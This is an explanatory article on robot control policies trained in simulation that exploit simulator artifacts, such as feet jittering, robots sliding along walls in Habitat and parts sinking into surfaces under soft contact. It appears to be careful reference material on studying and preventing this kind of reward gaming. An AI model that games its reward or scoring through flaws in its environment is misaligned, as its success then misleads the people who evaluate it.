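# Learned robot policies that exploit simulator artifacts and physics bugs

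## What a simulator exploit is

A simulator exploit is behavior by a learned robot controller that succeeds in simulation because of something that exists only there. The controller, which roboticists call a policy, maps what the robot senses to commands and is now usually a neural network. Roboticists often train policies in a simulator, a software model of the robot and its surroundings, because simulated robots cost little, break nothing, and can practice by the thousand in parallel. But no simulator copies the world exactly, and training rewards any behavior that scores well in the simulator, even if no physical robot could repeat it.

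In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) report a typical case. They built a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kilograms and a matching simulation. In early experiments, training produced policies that jittered the robot's feet at high speed. The jitter moved the simulated robot forward and earned a high reward, but it did not move the physical robot forward.

Such cases go back decades and occur with more than one training method. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected similar stories, some from the 1990s, from researchers who evolve simulated creatures. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of current practice, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) still warn that a policy can do very well in simulation solely by exploiting modeling errors and odd corner cases.

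### How training finds simulator errors

Training works by trial and error. The simulated robot starts in some position, the policy issues commands, the simulator computes what happens, and a reward function scores the result, for instance by the distance covered since the last step. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm then adjusts the policy so that commands followed by high reward become more likely. Evolutionary algorithms are cruder. They keep the controllers with the best scores, copy them with small random changes, and test the copies. Both methods take a lot of practice. Lupu and colleagues trained each of their later policies for 400,000 steps, about 13 hours of robot time.

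The quantity to maximize is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation E runs over what happens in the simulator. The real robot appears nowhere in it.

A simulator may have many small errors, some of which make the task harder than it really is and some easier. These errors do not cancel out, because training steers the policy away from situations where they reduce reward and toward situations where they increase it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives the same explanation for its own failed policies, that reinforcement learning finds the region where the simulator errs in the policy's favor. The word "exploit" does not imply intent here, because the policy cannot distinguish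 a good gait from a lucky error when both reach it as reward.

### One step of the simulation

Much of the opportunity for exploits lies in the physics engine. *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, by Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues, defines a physics engine as software that approximates physical interactions between objects. An engine cannot compute motion continuously, so it advances the simulation in short intervals called time steps. According to its documentation, MuJoCo, an engine common in robotics research, computes accelerations from the current state and commands, and a numerical integrator then moves the state forward by one time step.

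An artifact is a feature of the simulation that has no counterpart in the real world and comes from how the simulation's makers built it or how the computer calculates it. Artifacts can enter at any stage of the full cycle from sensing to reward.

1. The policy reads the sensors. A simulated camera returns a rendered picture, and a simulated joint sensor may return the exact angle without delay. Many simulators add only simple random noise of a fixed size, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, while real sensor noise changes with motion, temperature and lighting. A policy can come to depend on a quirk of the rendering or on a precision that no real sensor has.
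2. The policy issues commands, such as a target angle for each joint. On a real robot, low-level controllers and motor firmware filter these commands and limit how fast they can change, often in ways that the vendor keeps closed. A simulator without those layers accepts commands that flip from one extreme to the other at every step.
3. The motors turn commands into forces. Most simulators let them deliver torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, and a draining battery weakens them. Lupu and colleagues saw a delay of one time step in the cheaper of their motors and had not yet put it into their simulation.
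4. The engine looks for contacts. To save time it compares simplified shapes, and only at separate moments. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, a foot moving at 2 meters per second travels a centimeter between one check and the next, so it can end up inside the floor. Engineers call such an overlap of two solid bodies penetration. Programmers also decide what follows a contact, and some navigation simulators let a robot that has hit a wall slide along it.
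5. The engine solves for contact and friction forces. MuJoCo is among the engines that allow soft contact: the model permits some penetration and pushes back with a force that grows with it. Friction has to stay within the friction cone, the set of contact forces in which the sideways force is at most the friction coefficient times the normal force (the force that presses the surfaces together). Lupu and colleagues measured a coefficient of 0.6 for their robot on its floor, so a foot that presses down with 10 newtons can get at most 6 newtons of sideways grip. Approximations at this stage can produce a shove, or a grip, that no real floor would supply.
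6. The integrator advances the state. Its small errors can add energy from nowhere, above all in fast motion. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated swimmers that reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.
7. The reward function pays out. It often reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator, data that a real robot may not have. If a penalty depends on the engine's list of contacts, a collision that the engine misses costs nothing.

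Some simulators replace the physics engine with a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the robot's next state. The artifacts in these simulators are the network's prediction errors, which can occur in any state the recordings don't cover.

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of mismatch between simulation and reality into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. The last, which is easy to overlook, includes near-perfect communication, missing safety stops, and resets that put an object exactly where the task needs it, moving at a speed no one could give it by hand.

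### Ordinary model error

Roboticists use the term reality gap for all the differences between a simulated robot and environment and the real ones. Some also use it for exploitation, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon. The difference between them matters to anyone trying to repair a failed policy. The gap exists before any training, but an exploit exists only once a policy's success depends on some part of the gap, so that removing the artifact removes the success.

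Most of the gap between simulation and reality just makes a sound strategy work less well. If the simulated robot weighs a little less than the real one, a policy that has learned to walk may still walk on hardware, but more slowly, or it may overshoot its footholds. The Open Ant's later policies behaved quite differently from the jittering ones. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimeters per second, and ran each on the physical robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but their speed ranking changed, and the policy that had been fastest in simulation came sixth. Ordinary model error could explain that result, but so could a small artifact that inflated the fastest policy's simulated speed, and the ranking alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

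The size of the performance drop also does not show whether a policy exploits the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy's performance gap as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the absolute difference between its expected return in simulation and in reality. One wrong motor constant can make a sound gait collapse on hardware, which produces a large gap without any exploit. A policy that gets a tenth of its speed from an artifact may lose only that tenth.

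Checking the simulator's accuracy can miss the errors that policies exploit. The survey's measure of the dynamics gap averages the mismatch over states and actions that occur in the real environment, and a foot sunk two centimeters into a rigid floor is not among them. An engine could match every recording of a real robot and still contain such an error. For example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports that neural-network simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, were accurate on recordings held back from their training but useless for training policies.

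### Badly chosen rewards

People also confuse simulator exploits with rewards that measure the wrong thing. In the standard example, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he scored creatures on land by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to maintain their speed for longer.

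This behavior doesn't break the laws of physics, since a real tower also covers ground as it topples. Sims had rewarded speed, and falling produced it. He fixed the problem by changing the task rather than the physics engine, letting each creature settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah later had a similar problem when he tried to evolve jumping. He scored creatures by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole, kicked off, and fell head first while the foot of the pole swung up. This improved their scores almost tenfold, even though they hadn't jumped.

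A simulator exploit is a behavior that would stop working in a flawless simulation. The jittering Ant is one, because it would stay where it was. The falling tower would still collect its reward, so the fault there lies in the reward.

A simulator exploit can also be a misspecified reward when the simulator's own model computes the reward. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which ended up putting every atom at the same point. They class this as a misspecified reward because the energy model supplied the score. It fits the definition of an exploit just as well, because the model wrongly gave that arrangement a low energy.

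### Base set and implementation

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) gave an early and still useful explanation of why some policies survive the move to hardware. He argued that every simulation models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately.

Jakobi used the term "base set" for the interactions between robot and environment that a designer chooses to model. The parts of the simulation that correspond to these interactions are its base set aspects, and a controller can safely rely on them. The simulation also needs arbitrary values and processes to fill the remaining gaps before it can run, and Jakobi called these implementation aspects. A controller can come to depend on them too, although they have no basis in reality.

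Implementation aspects can be hard to spot. In one of Jakobi's examples, a designer knows that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The program has to return a specific value, so it might draw from the whole range or return 7 every time. The range is a base set aspect. Unless the real sensor happens to behave the same way, the program's method of choosing a value within the range is an implementation aspect, and a controller tuned to a constant 7 has learned something about the program rather than the sensor.

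Other fillers are deliberate. Jakobi wanted a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, to drive to the junction of a T-shaped maze and turn the correct way. To keep the program simple, he modeled two plain corridors and no junction. When the robot had gone far enough down the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of the second and turned it ninety degrees to face the wall. This left a continuous wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. A controller that steered by that back wall would have failed in the real maze, so Jakobi randomized the sensor readings from that stretch of wall from trial to trial to make them useless for steering.

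He gave two conditions that together suffice for transfer. The controller must be base set exclusive, meaning that its behavior depends only on base set aspects. It must also be base set robust, meaning that it tolerates inaccuracies in how the simulation reproduces the base set. He counted transfer as successful if the controller reliably did its task on the real robot, even if it moved differently than in simulation.

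Exploits typically violate exclusiveness, while ordinary model error tests robustness, but the division is not always clear. In an experiment that Jakobi and two colleagues reported in 1995, controllers came to depend on noise that exists in reality but was much stronger in the simulation.

Jakobi's random variation resembles what roboticists now call domain randomization, training over many versions of the simulation with varied masses, friction, delays or images. Brown and colleagues list surface friction, terrain roughness, the robot's mass distribution and outside disturbances as commonly varied. Varying such numbers does not change the form of the model, so the policy can still exploit an artifact that all the versions share. Jakobi saw the same limit in his own method, which works only if the randomized instances of an implementation aspect have nothing in common.

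### Three questions for every case

How much a reported exploit proves depends on the answers to three questions:

1. What was the artifact?
2. Did the advantage vanish when someone removed the artifact in simulation, left everything else unchanged, and ran the same policy again?
3. What did a physical robot do?

Removing the artifact in simulation provides most of the causal evidence. If a policy collapses when only the artifact changes, its success depended on the artifact. A failure on hardware cannot show this by itself, because hardware differs from the simulation in many ways at once. Hardware tests still matter because a corrected simulation may contain other errors that make the same behavior look better than it is.

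Few published cases provide complete evidence. The hardware result for the jittering Open Ant is clear but brief. Lupu and colleagues changed two settings that control the softness and damping of contact, and checked that rapid motor commands no longer made the simulated robot slide. This is good evidence about where the artifact lay. But they do not report running the original jittering policy in the corrected simulation, and they call the early experiments "unreported", so there are no scores to compare. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a swimming robotic fish, describes a simulated policy that commanded an oscillation too rapid for the motor to reproduce, but the researchers never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish.

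Such gaps mostly have ordinary causes. Someone who discovers an exploit usually wants a working robot, so they fix the engine and train again. The new policy may differ from the old one in every respect, so comparing the two can't replace rerunning the old one. Putting a suspect policy on hardware can damage the robot or hurt people nearby. Many evolved creatures never had a physical body to test. When researchers do test on hardware, they often report success rates, which, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, do not show where or why a transfer failed.

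Lehman and colleagues found that researchers tended to treat these episodes as obstacles, fix the bug, and pass the story on by word of mouth instead of publishing it, which makes the record even thinner. Their call for anecdotes brought in 90 submissions, from which they selected 32, not all of them about physics. The collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but it can't show how often, because researchers could only submit exploits they had noticed.

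## A measured case: robots that slid along simulated walls

One case, from indoor navigation, has numbers for all three questions. The robots are cheap and slow enough to run many tests on, and a single setting turns the artifact off. The simulator, Habitat, moves a virtual robot through 3D scans of real rooms. In a task called PointGoal navigation, the policy receives camera images and the goal's position relative to the robot. At each step it chooses to drive forward 25 centimeters, turn left, turn right, or stop.

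If a robot's forward step ran into an obstacle, the Habitat simulator by default let the robot slide along the surface instead of stopping it. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) traces this choice to game engines, where sliding gives the player smoother control. The simulators MINOS and DeepMind Lab also allow sliding by default.

A policy that can slide doesn't need to steer around a corner. It can drive into the wall at an angle, keep commanding "forward", and let the simulator carry it along. The scoring then adds a bonus. The usual score is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

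SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ* / max(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*),

where N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the robot's path, and ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest possible path. A robot that always succeeds but drives 8 meters where 6 would do scores 0.75. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from the old position to the new one. When the robot slid around a corner within a step, that line went through the wall, so the recorded path could come out shorter than any path a real robot could drive.

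### Nine policies in a real room and its copy

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether policies would rank the same on a physical robot as in Habitat. They arranged tall cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5-by-10-meter room, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat. The real and simulated runs used the same layouts, starting points and goals. The robot was a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled base with a camera. Position estimates from its own motion sensors were off by about 40 centimeters on average, so the researchers mounted a laser scanner that cut the error to about 7 centimeters. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimeters of the goal.

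They trained nine policies, none of them on the room itself. The policies differed in their camera input (color, depth, or depth estimated from color), in how much random noise disturbed their movements during training, and in whether training allowed sliding. Each policy drove five routes three times in each of the three arrangements, for a total of 405 real runs, which took 40.5 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

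To compare the two sets, Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated scores sᵢ and their real scores rᵢ:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²],

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. A value near 1 means that real scores rise with simulated ones in nearly a straight line. Adding the same amount to every simulated score leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it measures whether a simulator can tell better policies from worse ones, and a simulator that flatters all of them equally still gets full marks. The researchers also counted rank reversals, pairs of policies that swap order between simulation and reality. Nine policies form 36 pairs.

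They first tested under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition held entirely in simulation. The correlation was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL, with 9 rank reversals by SPL. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success rates on the robot varied widely. After the researchers tuned the test simulation, the correlations rose to 0.844 and 0.875, and the reversals fell to 5.

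Sliding reversed the simulated ranking of two of the policies that used estimated depth. The first, trained with sliding, scored an SPL of 0.80 in the simulated room, and the second, trained without sliding and with full movement noise, scored 0.75. On the robot, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.66. Turning sliding off in the simulated test changed the scores to 0.44 and 0.58, the same order as on the robot.

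### What the tuning changed

Kadian and colleagues kept the nine policies and their real scores fixed and tuned two settings of the test simulation, sliding (on or off) and the amount of random noise in the robot's movements. The noise ranged from none to the full level of a noise model based on LoCoBot measurements, in steps of a tenth. The best combination was no sliding and no noise. The challenge settings also had no noise, so the tuning changed only the sliding setting.

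Several other settings differed from the original challenge, but they were the same before and after the tuning, so they can't explain the gain. The researchers had made the simulated body wider and shorter to match the LoCoBot, matched the camera, raised the turning angle from 10 to 30 degrees, and cut the step limit from 500 to 200. The figure of 0.18 therefore applies to the challenge's simulator as adapted to one robot and one room. Prediction also depends on more than collisions, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned 3D models lowered the correlation by 23%.

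The exact correlations are uncertain. The researchers tried 22 combinations, kept the one that best fitted these nine policies, and did not report checking it on others. Nine policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. The direction of the change is more believable than its size because the change has a known mechanism.

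### The policies that had trained with sliding

Kadian and colleagues' results are milder than their statement that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. Three of their nine policies were trained with sliding. In the simulated room, these three averaged an SPL of 0.77 with sliding on and 0.57 with it off. On the robot, they averaged 0.61. Their score therefore fell by about a quarter when sliding was turned off and by about a fifth on the robot. Among the three policies that used color images, the one trained with sliding did best on the robot, scoring 0.61 against 0.33 and 0.44 for the other two.

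The laboratory may have been an easy test, since it was a single room with large boxes. The researchers also tested the policies on Gibson, a collection of scanned homes, offices and other buildings full of furniture. There the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 with sliding on and 0.34 with it off. No robot drove in those buildings, so the hardware result covers only the laboratory.

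The six policies trained without sliding also scored higher on Gibson when the test allowed sliding, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.46 when it didn't. But removing sliding lowered their scores by only 28%, compared with 44% for the three policies trained with it. Movement noise could explain some of that difference, because the six policies were trained with noise and the other three were not.

### A default that stayed on

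The 2020 Habitat Challenge disabled sliding, and *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), which describes the challenge, illustrates how sliding lets agents cheat. That year's rules for PointGoal navigation also added noise and removed the perfect position sensor, so comparing scores with the previous year's can't isolate the effect of sliding. Habitat still allowed sliding by default, and anyone who wanted the stricter rule had to set it in a configuration file.

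*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) examines FGPrompt, a leading system trained in a simulator that let robots slide along walls. In image goal navigation, the policy gets a photograph taken at the destination instead of coordinates, and has to find its way by comparing the photograph with its camera's view. FGPrompt, whose small image network was trained by reinforcement learning alone, had reached 92% success. That nearly equaled the 94% of DEBiT, a much larger system whose image network had first learned to estimate relative camera positions from pairs of pictures. The result suggested that this pre-training was unnecessary.

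Monaci and colleagues checked the public code of six navigation systems and found that five turned sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on, which they confirmed by installing and running it. Its repository contained a configuration file that would have turned sliding off, but the code did not appear to use it. FGPrompt was tested under the same setting as it was trained, so its scores did not reveal the problem.

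The researchers themselves then trained FGPrompt's image architecture and DEBiT, once with sliding and once without, under otherwise identical conditions, and tested them in 994 episodes in unfamiliar buildings. Both training and testing took place in simulation. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Test | FGPrompt's architecture | DEBiT (pre-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6 | 90.5 |
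| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| With sliding, then more training without | Without sliding | 65.7 | 79.6 |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7 | 81.7 |

The drop from 83.6% to 31.7% is between two different policies, each tested under the rule it was trained with. The second row shows the artifact removal test, which reran the same policies without sliding. Both systems lost about 30 percentage points. In that test, FGPrompt's architecture failed mainly by running out of time, mostly while far from the goal and stuck against an obstacle. Monaci and colleagues think it had probably learned to slide along obstacles and kept trying to.

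### Whether the task is simply harder

The lower scores under the strict rule may not show that these policies exploited anything, because stopping at every touch, instead of sliding past, makes the task harder for any policy. Monaci and colleagues partly accept this objection, acknowledging that an agent that hits a wall under the strict rule can often hardly move and usually has to turn before it can continue.

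*Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) also supports the skeptic. It reports results for agents that follow directions in everyday language through a building. When the agents were allowed to slide, success rose from 26.6% to 31.4% for one design and from 27.1% to 33.3% for another. They had learned by imitating correct choices of where to go next rather than by searching for reward, so they had less chance to discover a trick. Their gain looks more like the result of easier movement than of a learned trick, although part of the training procedure changed along with the sliding rule.

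The DEBiT results allow a rough split between the two explanations. A policy trained under the strict rule reached 81.7% under it, 8.8 points below DEBiT's result with sliding in both training and testing. The harder task could explain that gap. But the policy trained with sliding reached only 59.5% under the strict rule. This further drop of 22 points came from habits that worked only with sliding, and it was avoidable, since the same architecture did well on the strict task after training on it.

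FGPrompt's architecture does not fit this split. The policy trained with sliding beat the one trained without it, 54.6% to 31.7%. Both took the strict test, so the test's difficulty can't explain the gap. Monaci and colleagues suggest that training under the strict rule gave the second policy too little useful practice. An agent that keeps getting stuck seldom gets near the goal, so it rarely sees the view it is supposed to match with the photograph and learns little about the last few meters.

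They checked this by freezing the trained image networks and training a small add-on to read the goal's relative position from each. For pairs of images with enough overlap, the add-on gave the position to within 2 meters and 20 degrees 41.6% of the time using the network trained with sliding, and 31.9% of the time using the one trained without it. They also took the image network from the sliding-trained policy, attached a new decision-making part, and trained both under the strict rule. Success rose to 38.5%, compared with 31.7% for training from scratch. These results are evidence against the claim in the paper's introduction that unrealistic motion is bad for perception. Sliding gave the small network more practice at recognizing its goal, and the network kept that skill when sliding was no longer allowed.

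### Stopping at contact

The usual remedy is to stop the simulated robot when it touches something. In *Out of the Box*, Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021) noticed during training that their agent tended to hit obstacles, even though its reward penalized collisions. They report that such policies tend to get stuck on a real robot when they try to repeat the slide. To prevent this, they checked for a collision before every step and blocked forward motion if there was one, so the policy had to turn toward free space first. The resulting agent was more cautious about collisions of any kind.

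The policy trained without sliding ran 50 times on a LoCoBot, through offices and a corridor with ordinary furniture. It reached the goal in 60% of the runs and got stuck or ran out of steps in 14%, with an average bump rate of 60%. No policy trained with sliding drove the same routes, so these figures don't show how much disabling sliding helped. Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021) also blocked their agent at contact. In *Focus on Impact*, they report that it explored a real environment without getting stuck or bumping into things, but their evidence is video, without counts.

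Stopping at contact can make learning harder, as the 31.7% result shows. One compromise is to train with sliding first and then without it. Monaci and colleagues trained for 500 million steps with sliding and another 100 million without, which brought FGPrompt's architecture to 65.7%. DEBiT reached 79.6% that way, slightly less than when it trained without sliding from the start, so training with sliding first seems worthwhile only for a policy that can't learn the task otherwise.

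New simulators still include sliding. *Image2Sim* (2026) describes a navigation simulator in which a blocked agent slides along the obstacle, and calls this "physically plausible". That may be true for some robots, since a round robot that brushes a smooth wall at a shallow angle can scrape past. But the LoCoBot's bump sensors stop it on contact, so sliding is an artifact for a policy that will run on a LoCoBot.

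## Penetration and soft contact

Unlike Habitat's sliding rule, penetration can't be switched off, because it comes from the way physics engines compute contact. Real surfaces push on each other as soon as they touch, but simulated bodies often already overlap when the engine detects contact, and it must then compute a force to separate them. All the common methods permit some overlap, which a policy may learn to exploit.

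### Finding the contact

An engine first looks for bodies that touch or overlap. A model with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for a robot built from 20 shapes, so engines skip as many as they can. According to MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, the engine by default ignores collisions between shapes on the same body and between directly joined bodies, such as a thigh and a shin, which would otherwise be in permanent contact. Overlap between these pairs therefore produces no force.

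Engines also simplify shapes. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces a detailed mesh with its convex hull, the shape of a tight wrapping stretched around it. A mug then becomes solid, so nothing can go into it, but a policy could rest a ball on its open mouth. Users can prevent this by building the mug from several convex pieces. The *MuJoCo Integration* page for Newton, a newer simulator that can use MuJoCo to compute motion, warns that the conversion happens automatically and changes the collision boundary.

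Fast objects can pass through thin ones between collision checks. A 1-centimeter ball thrown at 10 meters per second travels 2 centimeters in a time step of 2 milliseconds, so it can be wholly in front of a 5-millimeter panel at one check and wholly behind it at the next. The engine then registers no contact or overlap and applies no force. Continuous collision detection addresses this by also examining the path between checks, but it takes extra computing time, and users can turn it off. Rapier's *integration parameters*, for example, include a number that disables it for the whole simulation when set to zero.

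### Springs and constraint solvers

The simplest way to separate two overlapping bodies is to put an imaginary spring and damper between them:

F = kδ + cδ′,

where δ is the depth of the overlap, δ′ is the speed at which it grows, k is the stiffness and c the damping. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, a 12-kilogram robot balanced on one foot sinks 1.2 centimeters into the floor. A stiffer spring reduces that, but its force can change so much within one time step that the bodies overshoot and the simulation becomes unstable. MuJoCo's developers blame the fact that the spring responds only to position and speed. It ignores the other forces that press the bodies together, so it is always correcting an error that it has just let in.

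A constraint solver instead takes all the forces into account and computes the contact forces that keep the bodies apart. In the classic version, called a linear complementarity problem, two touching bodies can press on each other or separate, but not both at once. With friction, this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Engines therefore approximate the solution, usually by improving a guess a limited number of times, and the remaining error can appear as overlap. PhysX and Bullet, which are used in both robotics and game development, broadly work this way.

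A solver also needs some means of removing overlap that already exists. ODE, the Open Dynamics Engine, has two settings for this. The error reduction parameter, or ERP, is the fraction of the overlap that the engine tries to remove in the next time step, 0.2 by default. Constraint force mixing, or CFM, makes the contact soft by letting the bodies violate the constraint in proportion to the contact force. In simplified form,

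v = ERP · δ/h + CFM · λ,

where v is the speed at which the bodies separate, h is the time step and λ is the contact force, with signs that depend on the engine's conventions. With CFM at zero, the engine treats the surfaces as hard, like steel.

These two settings are equivalent to a spring and damper:

ERP = hk/(hk + c), CFM = 1/(hk + c).

At a time step of 2 milliseconds, a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter and a damping of 80 newton-seconds per meter give an ERP of 0.2 and a CFM of 0.01. Halving the time step without changing ERP and CFM makes the equivalent spring twice as stiff. A policy trained at one time step can therefore encounter a stiffer or softer floor at another, even with the same settings.

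### How far MuJoCo lets bodies sink

MuJoCo drops the strict rule that bodies can't press and separate at the same time, and makes softness part of the model. For a single contact, the relative acceleration is approximately a blend of two values:

a = d · a_ref + (1 − d) · a_free, with a_ref = −bv − kr.

Here a_free is the bodies' acceleration without the contact, and a_ref is the acceleration of a damped spring with damping b and stiffness k. The distance between the surfaces is r, which is negative when they overlap, and v is the rate at which r changes. The impedance d lies between 0 and 1. There would be no contact at 0, and the contact would be perfectly hard at 1, which MuJoCo does not allow.

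When the impedance d is constant, a body in MuJoCo comes to rest at a penetration depth of a_free(1 − d)/stiffness, where a_free is the force pressing the body into the contact divided by its mass. The default time constant of 0.02 seconds corresponds to a stiffness of 2,500 per second squared. With d at 0.95, a body lying on the floor under its own weight sinks about 0.2 millimeters, too little to matter for most tasks. But the depth is greater when a robot pushes hard on a light object. If it presses a 50-gram part against a table with 20 newtons, the part sinks 8 millimeters.

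Penetration matters most for robot hands, which can apply large forces to light objects. A real fingertip touches a steel bolt on a small patch of its surface. A simulated fingertip that has sunk into the bolt may touch it at points on several sides, and so resist twists that would make the bolt slip out of a real hand. Aljalbout and colleagues list unstable grasps and spurious internal forces among the effects of simplified contact models. A success score that records only whether the object stayed up doesn't measure penetration depth, so it can also make a sunken grasp look better than it is.

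Other simulators have adopted the same model. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* uses the same damped spring and follows MuJoCo's conventions for setting its parameters. Newton converts its stiffness and damping values into MuJoCo's, and uses MuJoCo's defaults if either value is zero or negative. Those defaults don't describe any particular material, so a steel peg and a rubber foot are equally soft until someone changes the values.

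### Parts that squeeze into place

Assembly tasks leave little room for penetration errors. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a robot arm to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts. The pegs were 8 to 16 millimeters across, with 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters of clearance. In simulation, a slightly tilted peg can sink into the wall of the hole and keep going, whereas a real peg would jam. The researchers considered such overlaps unavoidable in fast simulation and expected policies that exploited them to transfer badly.

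They therefore changed the training instead of the engine. In each practice episode, a program picked 1,000 points on and inside the peg, checked whether any lay inside the wall of the socket, and recorded the greatest depth, D. If D exceeded 1 millimeter, training ignored the episode. Otherwise it multiplied the episode's total reward by

1 − tanh(D/ε),

where ε is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls. The factor is 1 when there is no overlap and shrinks as the overlap deepens, so a clean insertion earns more than one that cuts through the wall.

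Tang and colleagues compared this method, which combines discarding and weighting, with three others: no penetration check, discarding episodes with deep penetration without weighting the rest, and weighting without discarding. They tested each in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. The combined method succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on how much overlap they allowed in a success. The other three succeeded in at most 40%, whether the researchers counted every success or only those with less than 0.5 millimeters of overlap.

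The policy trained without the check scored badly both when every success counted and under the strict limit. If it had learned to force pegs through walls, it should have scored well when every success counted. This suggests that it didn't learn a successful exploit, although it is usually taken as the exploiting policy. A likelier explanation is that overlap kept it from learning the task. A peg partly sunk into the socket is close to its goal and earns some reward for that, so a policy may settle there and never learn to line the peg up. This doesn't explain why discarding and weighting each failed alone, and the paper's comparison can't confirm the explanation or rule it out.

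On a real arm, the trained policies fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 trials after a person placed it in the gripper. They succeeded in 107 of 120 when the robot also had to find the part, pick it up and carry it to the socket. Both sets included 20 trials with electrical plugs, which used the policy trained on pegs. The results include no policy trained without the penetration check, so they don't show how much the check helped on hardware. Several other measures could have contributed, including a controller that added up the policy's small corrections until the arm overcame its own friction.

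In ten of the first 120 trials, the part went in partway and then stopped, almost always because it had wedged against the socket. Simulated contact that gives way by half a millimeter would hide this problem. The training rule allowed overlaps of up to 1 millimeter, almost twice the clearance, although it reduced the reward for them. But wedging also depends on friction, which Tang and colleagues wanted to simulate more accurately, so soft contact is only one possible cause. On the gear task, the success rate was higher in real trials (92.5%) than in simulated ones (82.0%), though the conditions differed somewhat.

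### Being thrown out of an overlap

Sinking into a body can pay in another way, because the engine then has to push the two apart. Suppose a robot's foot is 1 centimeter deep in the floor, the time step is 2 milliseconds, and the engine tries to remove a fifth of the overlap per step. The foot has to rise 2 millimeters in 2 milliseconds, so the engine gives it an upward speed of

v = 0.2 × 0.01 m / 0.002 s = 1 m/s.

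If the legs are stiff enough for the whole 12-kilogram robot to move with the foot, it gains

E = ½mv² = ½ × 12 × 1² = 6 J,

and rises by v²/2g, about 5 centimeters. The motors did none of this work. The same overlap at a time step of 1 millisecond would produce 2 meters per second, 24 joules and a hop of 20 centimeters. Shorter steps usually make a simulation more accurate, and they do make deep overlaps rarer, but with a fixed correction fraction they make each overlap of a given depth more violent.

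The contact can't slow the foot on its way out, because it can push but not pull. After the first step, 8 millimeters of overlap remain and the engine's target speed drops to 0.8 meters per second, but the foot keeps its speed of 1 meter per second as it leaves the floor. *Perfectly inelastic collision not possible* (Brettle, 2024) describes this behavior in ODE. Brettle chose settings that should have made two colliding bodies stay together, but their outward speed rose to a maximum and never fell, and they bounced apart. His post is one user's account, but his suggested explanation, that contact forces can act only outward, agrees with the calculation.

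In MuJoCo, the size of the kick depends on the contact's time constant, not the time step. With the default of 0.02 seconds, a critically damped spring (one that returns as fast as it can without overshooting) moves a body out of a 1-centimeter overlap at a top speed of about 0.18 meters per second. The same 12-kilogram robot would gain about 0.2 joules and rise less than 2 millimeters. A softer contact therefore lets a body sink more easily but returns less energy from a given depth.

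Several engines let users limit how fast overlapping bodies are pushed apart. ODE sets no limit by default, but its manual recommends setting one to prevent deeply embedded objects from "popping". In Unity, a game engine that runs on PhysX, *ArticulationBody.maxDepenetrationVelocity* sets a similar limit for jointed bodies.

Another approach is for the engine to move the bodies apart with a temporary velocity and then discard that velocity, so the correction changes the robot's position without adding momentum that would launch it. Bullet calls its version split impulse. In *Contact penetration resolution*, a thread on Bullet's forum, one developer asks whether a separate step like this is better than ODE's method. A reply points out that ERP is ODE's name for Baumgarte stabilization, an older technique that makes the correction part of the constraint.

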